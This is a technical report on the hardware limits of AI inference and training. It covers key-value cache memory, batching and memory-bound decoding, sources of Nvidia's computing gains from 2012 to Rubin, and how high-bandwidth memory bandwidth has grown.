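The key-value cache stores a key and a value for each token in every key-value head of every layer. A head is one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key or value. In FP16, which uses 2 bytes per number, its cache takes 327,680 bytes per token. The cache takes 1.34 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long book. The model's weights take 140 GB. GPT-3, whose older design has many more key-value heads, would need 618 GB of cache at the longer length, compared with 350 GB for its weights.

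Suppose the model in the worked example has the same cache per token as Llama 3 70B. Each step now reads 100 GB of weights plus one cache for each request. The table shows the maximum tokens per second for the whole batch at 8 TB/s.

| Requests in the batch | Very short texts | 4,096 tokens each | 131,072 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 79 | 56 |
| 10 | 800 | 705 | 151 |
| 60 | 4,800 | 2,660 | 180 |
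| 280 | 22,400 | 4,700 | 185 |

With very short texts, 280 requests processed together produce 280 times as much text per second as one. With the longest texts, going from 10 requests to 280 raises total output per second by less than a quarter, and each user waits a second and a half for every token. Total output at that length can't exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the size of one request's cache, which is about 186 tokens a second, no matter how fast the arithmetic is.

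Batching raises the number of operations per byte read for the weights but not for attention, because each added request has its own keys and values to read. In Llama 3 70B, eight attention heads share each stored key and value, so the chip does 16 operations for every two-byte number it reads, or 8 operations per byte, at any batch size.

The table also assumes unlimited memory capacity. A B200 has 180 GB, so it would have 80 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 59 requests of 4,096 tokens or one of 131,072. Siavashi and colleagues reached this limit on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with 94 GB of memory. With Qwen3-32B, they could batch 32 requests only if each was shorter than about 3,000 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, they had room for four.

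### Reading prompts and training

A model reads the user's prompt in a phase called prefill, then writes its response in a phase called decode. During prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together because they already exist. With a 2,000-token prompt, it uses each weight 2,000 times per read, which is 4,000 operations per byte in FP8. This is well above the ridge point of about 560 for the chip in the worked example, so prefill is compute-bound.

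Training is usually compute-bound because the model processes many complete texts in parallel. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the model first has to write the answers it learns from.

Siavashi and colleagues found that the main matrix multiplications on the H100 NVL ran at 92 percent of peak arithmetic throughput during prefill and 7.9 percent during decode, with one to eight requests in a batch. The memory system ran at about 64 percent of its peak during those decode multiplications, so the chip was mostly busy moving data.

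Even the 7.9 percent figure overstates the useful work. The H100's matrix instructions process at least 64 rows at a time, and in decode each request fills only one. With a single request, the other 63 rows are padding, which the performance counter includes as work. For one multiplication in Llama 3 8B, Siavashi and colleagues put the useful arithmetic at about 0.11 percent of peak.

Prefill loses its advantage when most of the prompt is already cached, as when a user adds a line to a long conversation, because the chip then has few new tokens to process. In an extreme test, with over 99 percent of the prompt cached, throughput in the same multiplications fell to 22.6 percent.

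The difference between the phases also appears in energy use. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on an H200 with 16 requests of about 4,000 tokens each. Lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens raised the total energy from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules, or about 0.59 joules per extra output token. Subtracting the energy used for output leaves roughly 68 joules per request, or 0.017 joules per prompt token. Even if all of that went on reading the prompt, writing a token took about 35 times as much energy as reading one. The model is very small, and the ratio could differ a good deal for larger ones.

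In the same study, batching 16 requests cut the energy per output token by a factor of 6.31 with 512-token prompts, but only 1.17 with 4,000-token prompts. The answers in this test were only 10 tokens long, so most of the energy went on prefill, which already makes good use of each weight and gains little from batching. The smaller saving with long prompts is therefore not clear evidence of an effect from the key-value cache.

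### Evidence from real models and chips

To isolate the effect of generating text token by token, Gholami and colleagues profiled three older models on an Intel server processor, one request at a time. BERT-Base and BERT-Large read a whole text in parallel, while GPT-2 generates text one token after another. The comparison is fairly clean because GPT-2 and BERT-Base have largely the same dimensions and need about the same number of operations. GPT-2 still took much longer than BERT-Base, and longer even than BERT-Large, which does more arithmetic. It moved orders of magnitude more data because it read its weights again for every token. But the test used a general-purpose processor and no batching, which is the case where memory matters most.

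In *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025), Recasens, Agullo and colleagues tested the effect of batching on four models, using an H100 with 64 GB of memory. OPT-2.7B, a small model from Meta, produced 225 tokens a second with one request and 7,607 with 256 requests, so throughput rose 33.8 times rather than 256 times. Researchers had often attributed such shortfalls to the arithmetic units reaching their limit. Recasens and colleagues found that, at the largest batches, attention used 93 to 96 percent of the available memory bandwidth but under 4 percent of the arithmetic speed they took as the chip's limit. At every batch size, attention performed between 0.5 and 1 operation for each byte moved to or from memory.

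The key-value cache can explain most of that shortfall. OPT-2.7B has about 5.4 GB of weights, but its query heads don't share key-value heads, so its cache takes as much memory per token as Llama 3 70B's. The test requests averaged about 330 tokens midway through their answers. The caches for 256 such requests take about 28 GB, five times as much as the weights, and with that included, the reading-time formula predicts a gain of a little over 40 times. CPU processing took a growing share of the time as batches grew, which probably explains part of the rest. Larger models have more weights relative to their cache, so they would gain more from batching at these short lengths.

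The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, 1,979 TFLOP/s in dense FP8, and differ only in their memory, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of memory. Nvidia lists the H200's bandwidth at 4.8 TB/s, 43 percent more than the H100's 3.35 TB/s. The roofline model predicts a 43 percent gain for purely memory-bound work and none for purely compute-bound work.

Nvidia reported that in the March 2024 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B up to 28 percent faster than the H100 at the same 700 watts. With a 1,000-watt limit, the H200 was 43 to 45 percent faster.

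The second figure matches the difference in bandwidth only by coincidence. Nvidia says the H200 was compute-bound in this test, which would explain why more power helped. More power lets a chip run at a higher clock rate, which speeds up arithmetic but not memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that lowering the H200's clock rate slows prefill, while the multiplications in decode are limited by memory at any clock rate. The 28 percent reflects the H200's larger memory as well as its bandwidth. The model fits in that memory, so Nvidia could run it without splitting it between chips, which reduced communication.

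Nvidia also advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast as the H100 on this model, with prompts of about 2,000 tokens and answers of 128. According to the small print, the H200 handled 32 requests at once and the H100 only 8. By the formulas above, prefill with 8-bit weights takes at least 0.145 seconds per request on either chip. Decode takes another 0.36 seconds on the H100 and 0.08 on the H200, so the H200 should be about 2.3 times as fast. If both chips handled 8 requests, it would be only about 1.3 times as fast. Most of the advertised gain therefore comes from the larger batch, for which the H200 has far more room in memory.

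SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, found even larger gaps in 2026 when it compared the two chips on DeepSeek R1, a large mixture-of-experts model. At three settings, the H200 produced 2.4, 3.5 and 4.9 times as many tokens per chip as the H100. Bandwidth alone can't explain these ratios. The most likely reason is memory capacity. DeepSeek R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 GB in FP8, which is too much for a server with eight H100s (640 GB) but fits on one with eight H200s (1,128 GB). The number of simultaneous requests also differed between the chips, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one specification.

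### When bandwidth is not the limit

Decode can become compute-bound with large batches and short texts, possibly at smaller batches than the formula suggests. On the H100 NVL, the formula gives a break-even batch of 214 requests in FP16. Siavashi and colleagues estimated from performance counters that, for the main multiplications, the arithmetic units would become as busy as the memory system at 25 to 49 requests. In their test with 32 requests, the arithmetic units reached 72 percent of their peak on two models and 52 percent on Llama 3 8B. Half of that work was padding, since 32 requests fill only half of a 64-row instruction. The lower threshold therefore reflects wasted arithmetic, and the chip could still do more useful work at that point.

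Memory bandwidth may not always limit attention either. In the same tests, the attention software spent more time waiting for other steps to finish than for data. For Llama 3 8B with texts of about 8,200 tokens, batching 32 requests raised output only 3.6-fold, although bandwidth would have allowed about 11-fold. This conflicts with the findings of Recasens and colleagues, but they used different attention software and older models, which do less arithmetic per byte of cache, so both results could be right for their own setups. Faster memory would help less in the newer setup until programmers improve the software.

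A model serving a single user on a fast chip can also run well below the speed its memory bandwidth allows. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, one request at a time. With Qwen 2.5 7B and a short text, the L4, a cheap card with 0.3 TB/s of bandwidth, reached 81 percent of the speed its bandwidth allowed. The H100, with 11 times the bandwidth, reached only 27 percent of its own limit.

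Chen attributes the gap to the time the main processor takes to start each small program on the GPU. This overhead is much the same on every GPU, so it takes up a larger share of a shorter step. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of programs and replayed it with one command. The H100 became 26 percent faster and the L4 only 3 percent faster, which supports the explanation but leaves the H100 at about a third of its limit.

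Better software seems to close most of the remaining gap. Siavashi and colleagues used vLLM, a program for serving models, and measured 5.27 milliseconds per token for Llama 3 8B with one request. Reading the weights and cache at the full 3.9 TB/s would take about 4.2 milliseconds, so the chip reached roughly 80 percent of its bandwidth limit. The two studies used different models and H100 versions, but those differences are too small to explain the gap between 27 and 80 percent, so Chen's result is better evidence of how unoptimized software performs than of what the H100 can do.

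Splitting a model across several chips divides the memory reads among them, but the chips must then exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil estimates that each exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows, so beyond some number, adding more slows the answer. Suppose the 100-billion-weight model has 80 layers, with four exchanges per layer and one microsecond for each hop between chips. Erdil's formula then gives a best case of about 380 tokens a second per user, with 11 or 12 chips. Doubling every chip's memory bandwidth would raise this to about 510 tokens a second, a gain of 35 percent.

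Memory has a delay between a request for data and the data's arrival. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that this delay has not improved, even as bandwidth has grown. Such fixed delays dominate when a model takes less than a millisecond per token. Engineers can hide some of them by overlapping work. TileRT, which runs the whole decoding process as one continuous GPU program, reached 500 tokens a second for a single user running GLM-5, a 744-billion-weight model, on a server with B200s.

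## Where do the gains in computing speed come from?

Most of the increase in accelerators' advertised speeds has come from multiplying shorter numbers and doing many more multiplications per instruction. Smaller transistors made room for the new circuits but did less to make them efficient, because shrinking a transistor no longer cuts its power use in proportion. Nvidia has also put more silicon and more electricity into each GPU. Some of the gains from these changes can't be repeated.

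### Nvidia's breakdown of its own progress

In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, divided ten years of progress into four factors. His comparison ran from the K20X of 2012, which did about 4 trillion FP32 operations a second, to the H100, which does about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. He extended it to Blackwell and FP4 in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a lecture at the National University of Singapore.

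| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions (mainly matrix units) | 12.5 times | about 13 times |
| Finer manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Second die | – | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |

Dally gave no figure for complex instructions in the later version, so the factor of 13 comes from dividing 5,000 by the other factors. On a logarithmic scale, the finer process accounts for 13 percent of the gain in both versions, and shorter numbers for about 40 percent.

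The total gains are easy to check against datasheets, but the share credited to process depends on how it is measured. Dally used performance per watt, which leaves out the extra transistors that a finer process fits on a chip. Kepler, the 2012 design, has 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. The H100's matrix units would not have fit on the older chip. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) lists rising transistor counts first among the causes of progress. Both accounts can be right, since the new designs needed the extra transistors.

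Dally's list also has no factor for power, although the GPU power limit rose from 300 W on the P100 to 1,000 W on the B200, so his other factors must include the effect of that increase.

Huang's law, the thousandfold gain between those same two GPUs, also mixes number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it uses only five chips and compares each one at the shortest format it supports, though shorter numbers are less useful for many purposes. Its rate of 138 percent a year is nearly double their own highest estimate, 73 percent, which is for FP16 with sparsity. Without the gains from shorter numbers and sparsity, datasheet figures show a 106-fold increase over the eight years, or 79 percent a year. Even that rate is unusually high because the comparison starts with the last generation before matrix units.

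### Shorter numbers

Long multiplication involves multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other. Binary multiplication works the same way, so numbers twice as long need about four times as many steps, and a circuit that does all the steps at once needs about four times the area. Dally's figures for an older 45-nanometer process roughly fit this rule. A 32-bit integer multiplier takes up 12 times the area of an 8-bit one and uses about 16 times the energy. For floating-point numbers, going from 16 to 32 bits multiplies the area by 4.7 and the energy by 3.4.

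Halving the bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed instead of quadrupling it, possibly because the resources needed to move a number grow only in proportion to its length. Lenovo Press, Lenovo's documentation site, lists the B200 at 2.25 PFLOP/s in dense FP16, 4.5 in FP8 and 9 in FP4. Rubin's speed, however, more than quadruples from FP16 to FP8, then doubles to 35 PFLOP/s in FP4.

Dally's factor of 16 for the move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers follows the multiplication rule. If each halving of the bits only doubled speed, shorter numbers would account for a factor of 4, and the factor for complex instructions would have to rise from 12.5 to 50 to give the same total. The true factor for shorter numbers is probably above 4. The H100's matrix units run four times as fast in FP8 as in TF32, which takes up 32 bits but drops some of them before multiplying, so full 32-bit arithmetic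 would be slower still.

### More work per instruction

Before a GPU can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it needs. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules on a 45-nanometer process. A single FP16 multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so if each instruction performs only one, about 95 percent of the energy is overhead.

An instruction that does four multiply-and-adds reduces the overhead to 83 percent of the total energy. The V100's matrix instruction does 64, which together take 110 picojoules, and the overhead falls to 21 percent. The total energy per multiply-and-add drops from 31.5 picojoules to 2.2, a 14-fold improvement, close to Dally's estimate for complex instructions.

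Little of this overhead remains. Dally put it at about 11 percent for the GPUs Nvidia was shipping in 2026, so removing it entirely would cut energy use by at most about a ninth.

Matrix units can still grow. The H100's matrix units do twice as much work per clock cycle as the A100's, and Nvidia says Rubin's do twice as much as Blackwell's. But larger units need more arithmetic circuits, which take more transistors and power. They are also harder to fill, so small decode batches have to be padded.

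### Skipping zeros

Structured sparsity works because neural networks perform nearly as well without many of their weights. Software sets the two smallest of every four neighboring weights to zero, then retrains the network so that the remaining weights make up for the loss. The chip stores only the nonzero weights and their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs. The pattern is fixed because irregular gaps would leave some arithmetic units idle. Dally says he spent four or five years on less regular schemes that mostly failed.

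Sparsity also adds less to advertised speeds than it once did. It doubles the B200's FP4 speed but adds only a third to the B300's, for which Nvidia lists 144 PFLOP/s with sparsity and 108 without for eight GPUs. On Rubin it adds 43 percent. A stricter pattern, such as one nonzero weight in four, could in principle double the speed again, but the network would lose more of its weights.

Rubin can also apply the two-in-four pattern to attention scores while the model runs. This speeds up part of the attention calculation without pruning beforehand.

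### Why smaller transistors deliver less

For decades, chips became faster mainly because transistors became smaller. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's article on Dally's first talk, Merritt traces part of the explanation to a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard of IBM and coauthors. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and lower its voltage by the same factor, the transistor switches faster and its power use falls in proportion to its area. A chip of a given size can then hold more transistors, and faster ones, without running hotter.

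This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion as transistors shrank. Each new process still fits more transistors into the same area, but running them all at full speed now produces more heat.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives estimates for recent processes, with the 12-nanometer process set to 1.

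| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A 3-nanometer chip can hold seven times as many transistors as a 12-nanometer chip of the same size. Each transistor uses 43 percent as much power, so the whole chip would draw about three times as much power. At constant power, the new process would allow only about 2.3 times as much work. This is roughly consistent with Dally's factor of 3 for the longer move from 28 to 4 nanometers.

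The same limit applies to clock speeds. According to the article, 7-nanometer circuits can switch about 1.7 times as fast as 16-nanometer ones. Yet the 7-nanometer A100 runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second, slightly slower than the 16-nanometer P100. Nvidia used the new process to add transistors instead of raising the clock rate. The H100's clock is about 30 percent faster than the A100's, but its power limit is 75 percent higher.

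Transistors have also stopped getting much cheaper. Their cost fell 38 percent between the 12- and 7-nanometer processes but only 4 percent between 5 and 3 nanometers. The 4 percent figure is uncertain, because multiplying the table's wafer prices by its areas gives a fall of 21 percent. Either way, a chip with twice as many transistors now costs considerably more to make.

*Defying Moore* also estimates that moving from 12 to 3 nanometers would speed up typical AI programs by at most 2.9 times. This looks like independent support for Dally's small factor, but it measures something else. The calculation divides a program's running time into three parts: 64 percent for arithmetic, 26 percent for memory transfers and 10 percent for delays. It assumes that arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast, delays shrink somewhat and memory bandwidth stays the same:

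speedup = 1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9

Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no delays, the speedup would be only 3.8-fold, so the low result comes mostly from holding memory bandwidth constant. The assumed 14.5-fold gain in arithmetic is probably too high, because it combines 6.7 times the density with more than twice the clock speed, and the article's power figures suggest that such a chip would run very hot.

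### More silicon and more power

Standard lithography machines, which print chips, can make a die no larger than 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 mm². Nvidia's P100 was 610 mm², which left room to grow, but the V100 was already 815 mm², and the A100 and H100 are about the same size as the V100.

Large dies are also more likely to contain defects, so designers include spare parts. The full H100 chip has 18,432 ordinary cores, but Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 working, so the company can switch off faulty cores instead of discarding the chip.

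Since Blackwell, Nvidia has gotten around the size limit by joining two dies. Earlier products such as the K80 also had two dies on one board, but the link between them was relatively slow. Blackwell's link is fast enough for software to treat the pair as one GPU. Because of the second die, Dally said the 5,000-fold gain was really 2,500-fold.

Chipmakers can keep adding dies, but each one needs its own silicon, power and cooling. Nvidia's Rubin still has two. Nvidia had planned a version with four, but HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports that the company cancelled it because of technical problems.

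Raising the power limit also makes a GPU faster, as long as the cooling can remove the extra heat. But a data center with a fixed electricity supply gains less than the speedup per GPU, because it can run fewer of the new GPUs.

### Dividing out bits, area and power

Datasheet figures can show how much progress remains after removing these effects. The table below uses the dense FP16 speeds and power limits given earlier. Die areas and transistor counts for the first three GPUs come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*, and those for the H100 come from Wccftech. The B200's transistor count comes from the server vendor Exxact, and Rubin's comes from HWCooling. The B200's area is an estimate based on Dally's description of two dies at the maximum size.

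| GPU | Process | Silicon area | Transistors | TFLOP/s per mm² | TFLOP/s per billion transistors | TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16 nm | 610 mm² | 15.3 billion | 0.03 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 815 mm² | 21.1 billion | 0.15 | 5.9 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 826 mm² | 54.2 billion | 0.38 | 5.8 | 0.78 |
| H100 | TSMC 4N | 814 mm² | 80 billion | 1.2 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| B200 | TSMC 4NP | about 1,600 mm² | 208 billion | 1.4 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
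| Rubin | 3 nm | about 1,600 mm² | 336 billion | 2.5 | 11.9 | 1.7–2.2 |

The step from the H100 to the B200 is the simplest to analyze because the two chips are made with closely related processes. With sparsity, the H100 reaches 3,958 TFLOP/s in FP8 and the B200 reaches 18,000 in FP4, or 4.5 times as much. When both use FP8, the B200 is 2.3 times as fast. It also has about twice as much silicon, so speed per square millimeter rose only about 15 percent.

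The B200's power limit is 43 percent higher than the H100's, so speed per watt rose 1.6 times. Dividing the gain by both area and power would count the second die twice, since much of the extra power goes to running it. The extra silicon probably also explains part of the improvement per watt. Each of the B200's two dies has about 500 W available, while the H100's single die has 700 W. A chip does more work per joule at a lower voltage and clock rate, so spreading the work over two dies saves energy.

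The next table adds a longer span, from the P100's dense FP16 speed to Rubin's sparse FP4 speed:

| | H100 to B200 | P100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised gain | 4.5 times | about 2,360 times |
| Due to sparsity | none | 1.4 times |
| Due to shorter numbers | 2 times | 8.8 times |
| Remaining gain, in dense FP16 | 2.3 times | 189 times |
| Remaining gain per mm² of silicon | about 1.15 times | about 72 times |
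| Remaining gain per watt | 1.6 times | 25–31 times |

The last two rows are alternatives, each starting from the dense FP16 gain. The 72-fold gain per square millimeter is the product of two nearly equal factors. Rubin has 8.4 times as many transistors per square millimeter as the P100, and each transistor contributes 8.6 times as much FP16 speed.

About two-thirds of that second improvement, on a logarithmic scale, had come by 2017, when the V100's matrix units raised speed per transistor 4.3-fold in a single generation. Speed per transistor has only doubled in the nine years since, and all of that doubling came with the H100 in 2022. In dense FP16, neither the B200 nor Rubin gets more speed from each transistor than the H100 did.

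Rubin doesn't improve on the B200's FP16 speed per watt either, and may be worse, depending on which reported power limit is right. It improves in shorter formats. Dense FP8 speed rose from 4.5 TFLOP/s per watt on the B200 to between 7.6 and 9.7 on Rubin. Some of Rubin's extra power goes to its faster memory and links, so these ratios understate the improvement in the arithmetic units.

### What is left below 4 bits

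Four bits can represent only 16 values. In the usual 4-bit floating-point format, they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. A model's weights vary far more than that, so Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. One group's values might run from −6 to 6 and another's from −0.06 to 0.06. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, bringing the total to 4.5 bits.

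Software can also choose the scale to suit the most common values. In Dally's example, most weights are between −0.2 and 0.2, but a few are as far out as 0.8. Clipping weights to the narrower range distorts the outliers but makes the steps between the remaining values a quarter of the size. He estimates that choosing the best cutoff makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6, and that scaling values in small groups improves accuracy roughly as much as adding another bit.

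These estimates measure the error in storing individual numbers, which doesn't directly show how well a finished model performs. Low precision is harder to use for training than for running a model because small errors can build up over many updates. Nvidia is nevertheless selling hardware for training in NVFP4, and its Rubin specifications list a rate of 35 PFLOP/s, twice that of FP8.

When asked in 2026 what would follow FP4, Dally said it was possible to go "quite a bit less than four bits" but withheld details about upcoming GPUs. He said coding methods can store some symbols in less than one bit on average, but that the easy steps were over and the next one would be harder than going from FP32 to FP16.

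One possible reason, based on his energy figures, is that addition takes a larger share of the energy as the numbers being multiplied get shorter. Multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules, and adding the product to a 32-bit running total takes 0.1. If multiplication energy falls with the square of the number of bits, the combined energy drops from 0.30 picojoules at 8 bits to 0.15 at 4 bits, but only to 0.11 at 2 bits. The first halving saves half the energy, and the second saves only a quarter. Shorter running totals would save energy too, but a sum of thousands of products needs more bits than each product.

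Memory savings shrink less than the gains in computing speed as numbers get smaller. With the same scale factors, 2-bit numbers would take 2.5 bits each, compared with 4.5 for 4-bit numbers, so a chip could read 1.8 times as many weights per second.

Engineers can also make better use of the same number of bits. Dally favors logarithmic numbers, in which each value is a fixed percentage larger than the last. In a 4-bit example, their largest rounding error is 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for floating-point numbers and 33 percent for integers. Multiplying two logarithmic numbers only requires adding their exponents. Adding the numbers themselves is harder because the chip has to convert them first, but it can sort the products into a few groups, sum each group and convert only the totals. According to Dally, designers have mostly stayed with floating-point numbers because those are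 almost as accurate and more familiar.

More efficient circuits could help too. An experimental Nvidia chip that Dally described in 2023 did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, about ten times the B200's dense FP4 figure. But the chip measured only 0.15 mm², and its power figure didn't include HBM stacks or links to other GPUs. It reached that efficiency at its lowest voltage, where it presumably ran at its lowest clock rate, less than a tenth of its maximum. Matching the chip's maximum throughput at that setting would take nearly 12 times as much silicon.

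## What determines how fast high-bandwidth memory improves?

The bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) depends on how many stacks fit beside the processor, how many data connections each stack has and how fast each connection runs. Bandwidth grew 26-fold from Nvidia's P100 to Rubin, because the number of stacks and the number of connections per stack each doubled and the speed of each connection rose about 6.5-fold. Connection speed rose with every new type of HBM until HBM4, whose standard instead doubled the number of connections per stack, which had not changed since the first HBM standard in 2013.

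Capacity depends on how many dies manufacturers can stack and how many bits each die holds. Increasing it involves different obstacles, and the hardest to overcome is that the memory cell has almost stopped shrinking.

### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM stores data in the same kind of cell as dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of a laptop. Patel, Koch and Tanj explain in *The Memory Wall* (SemiAnalysis, 2024) that the differences between types of DRAM are almost entirely in the circuits around the cells. For example, an HBM die has 256 data connections, compared with 16 on a chip of the low-power memory used in phones.

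To build a stack, a memory maker etches narrow holes into each DRAM wafer and fills them with metal to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the wires reach both faces and the silicon is only about 50 micrometers thick, thinner than most human hairs. It cuts the wafer into dies and stacks eight or 12 of them, usually joining them with tiny solder bumps. More than 1,200 signal wires run up through a stack, and a misaligned die can ruin all the others.

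A base die under the memory dies passes data between them and the processor and contains circuits for testing the stack. A packaging company, usually TSMC, mounts the finished stacks next to the processor on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with much finer wires than a circuit board can have. Rubin needs 16,384 data connections between its processor and memory, far too many for a circuit board. Some newer packages have small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer.

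All this makes HBM expensive. The vertical wires take up so much space that an HBM die is twice the size of a standard DRAM die with the same capacity. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as standard memory. They attributed about half of the H100's manufacturing cost to HBM, and about 60 percent of Blackwell's. HBM's high cost is probably one reason bandwidth per dollar has improved slowly.

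### Where the 26-fold gain came from

A chip's peak memory bandwidth follows from three numbers:

bandwidth = stacks × connections per stack × pin speed ÷ 8

Pin speed is the number of bits each connection carries per second, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. For the P100, 4 × 1,024 × 1.43 ÷ 8 gives 732 gigabytes per second (GB/s). For Rubin, 8 × 2,048 × 9.375 ÷ 8 gives 19,200 GB/s.

Nvidia publishes bandwidth more consistently than pin speed, so the last column of this table comes from running the formula backwards.

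| GPU | Memory type | Stacks | Connections per stack | Bandwidth | Pin speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | HBM2 | 4 | 1,024 | 0.73 TB/s | 1.4 Gb/s |
| V100 | HBM2 | 4 | 1,024 | 0.90 TB/s | 1.8 Gb/s |
| A100, 80 GB | HBM2e | 5 | 1,024 | 2.04 TB/s | 3.2 Gb/s |
| H100 | HBM3 | 5 | 1,024 | 3.35 TB/s | 5.2 Gb/s |
| H200 | HBM3e | 6 | 1,024 | 4.8 TB/s | 6.3 Gb/s |
| B200 | HBM3e | 8 | 1,024 | 8.0 TB/s | 7.8 Gb/s |
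| Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 2,048 | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s |

The input figures for Rubin are consistent with its other specifications. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) lists eight stacks of 36 GB, which add up to the 288 GB that Nvidia advertises. Nvidia also gives 38.5 TB/s for a board with two Rubin GPUs, or 19.25 TB/s each. The total of 1,400 TB/s for 72 GPUs implies slightly more, 19.4 TB/s each, but it appears to be rounded.

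On a logarithmic scale, pin speed accounts for 58 percent of the bandwidth gain from the P100 to Rubin, while the extra stacks and the wider connection account for 21 percent each. Pin speed rose about 21 percent a year over the decade. The mix differed in individual generations. The H200's 43 percent advantage over the H100 came about equally from a sixth stack and faster pins (1.20 × 1.19 = 1.43).

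Rubin's large jump in bandwidth came mostly from the wider connection. Its pins are only 20 percent faster than the B200's, and it has the same number of stacks. With 1,024 connections per stack and its actual pin speed, Rubin would have had 9.6 TB/s, close to the 10 TB/s that the earlier trend predicted. The doubled width can therefore account for all of Rubin's lead over the trend. It would be a mistake to project the ten-year growth rate of 39 percent forward without another such doubling or more stacks.

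### What the standards fix

JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, decides how many connections an HBM stack has, where they are and how tall the stack may be. This lets chip designers buy compatible stacks from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, the three companies that make nearly all HBM. The first standard appeared in 2013, and HBM was used in a graphics card before it was used in any AI accelerator.

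| Type | Year | Connections per stack | Top pin speed | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1 Gb/s | 128 GB/s |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2 Gb/s, later 2.4 | 256 GB/s, later 307 |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 1,024 | 3.2 Gb/s | 410 GB/s |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 1,024 | about 9.6 Gb/s | about 1,200 GB/s |
| HBM4 | 2025 | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s | 2,048 GB/s |

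Each year is when JEDEC published the standard, except for HBM3E, which is listed with the year volume sales began and the speed memory makers advertised. Bandwidth per stack rose 16-fold in 12 years, or 26 percent a year.

JEDEC set a lower pin speed for HBM4 than memory makers were already reaching with HBM3E. It could do this because HBM4 has twice as many connections, and a stack can deliver more data through many slow wires than through fewer fast ones. The three terms in the formula can therefore partly substitute for one another, and a jump in width can replace several years of progress in pin speed.

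Memory makers can also sell stacks that run faster than the standard's pin speed if a customer wants them and the processor can handle the signals. Nvidia ran the P100's and H100's memory well below the top speeds in the table, but Rubin's pins run 17 percent above JEDEC's figure for HBM4.

HBM4E, the next type, was still at the sampling stage in 2026. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* gives 2027 as the expected launch year.

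### Why Rubin's bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s

Nvidia changed Rubin's bandwidth several times before the GPU shipped. The number of stacks and connections stayed the same, so each change came from a different pin speed.

| When Nvidia gave the figure | Bandwidth | Pin speed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 TB/s | 6.3 Gb/s |
| January 2026 | about 22 TB/s | 10.7 Gb/s |
| October 2026 | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s |

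TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) attributes the January increase to competition from AMD's MI455X, part of the MI400 series. A 10 percent increase to 22 TB/s would start from around 20 TB/s, so Nvidia had probably already raised the target from 13 TB/s. The total rise from 13 to 22 TB/s is about 70 percent.

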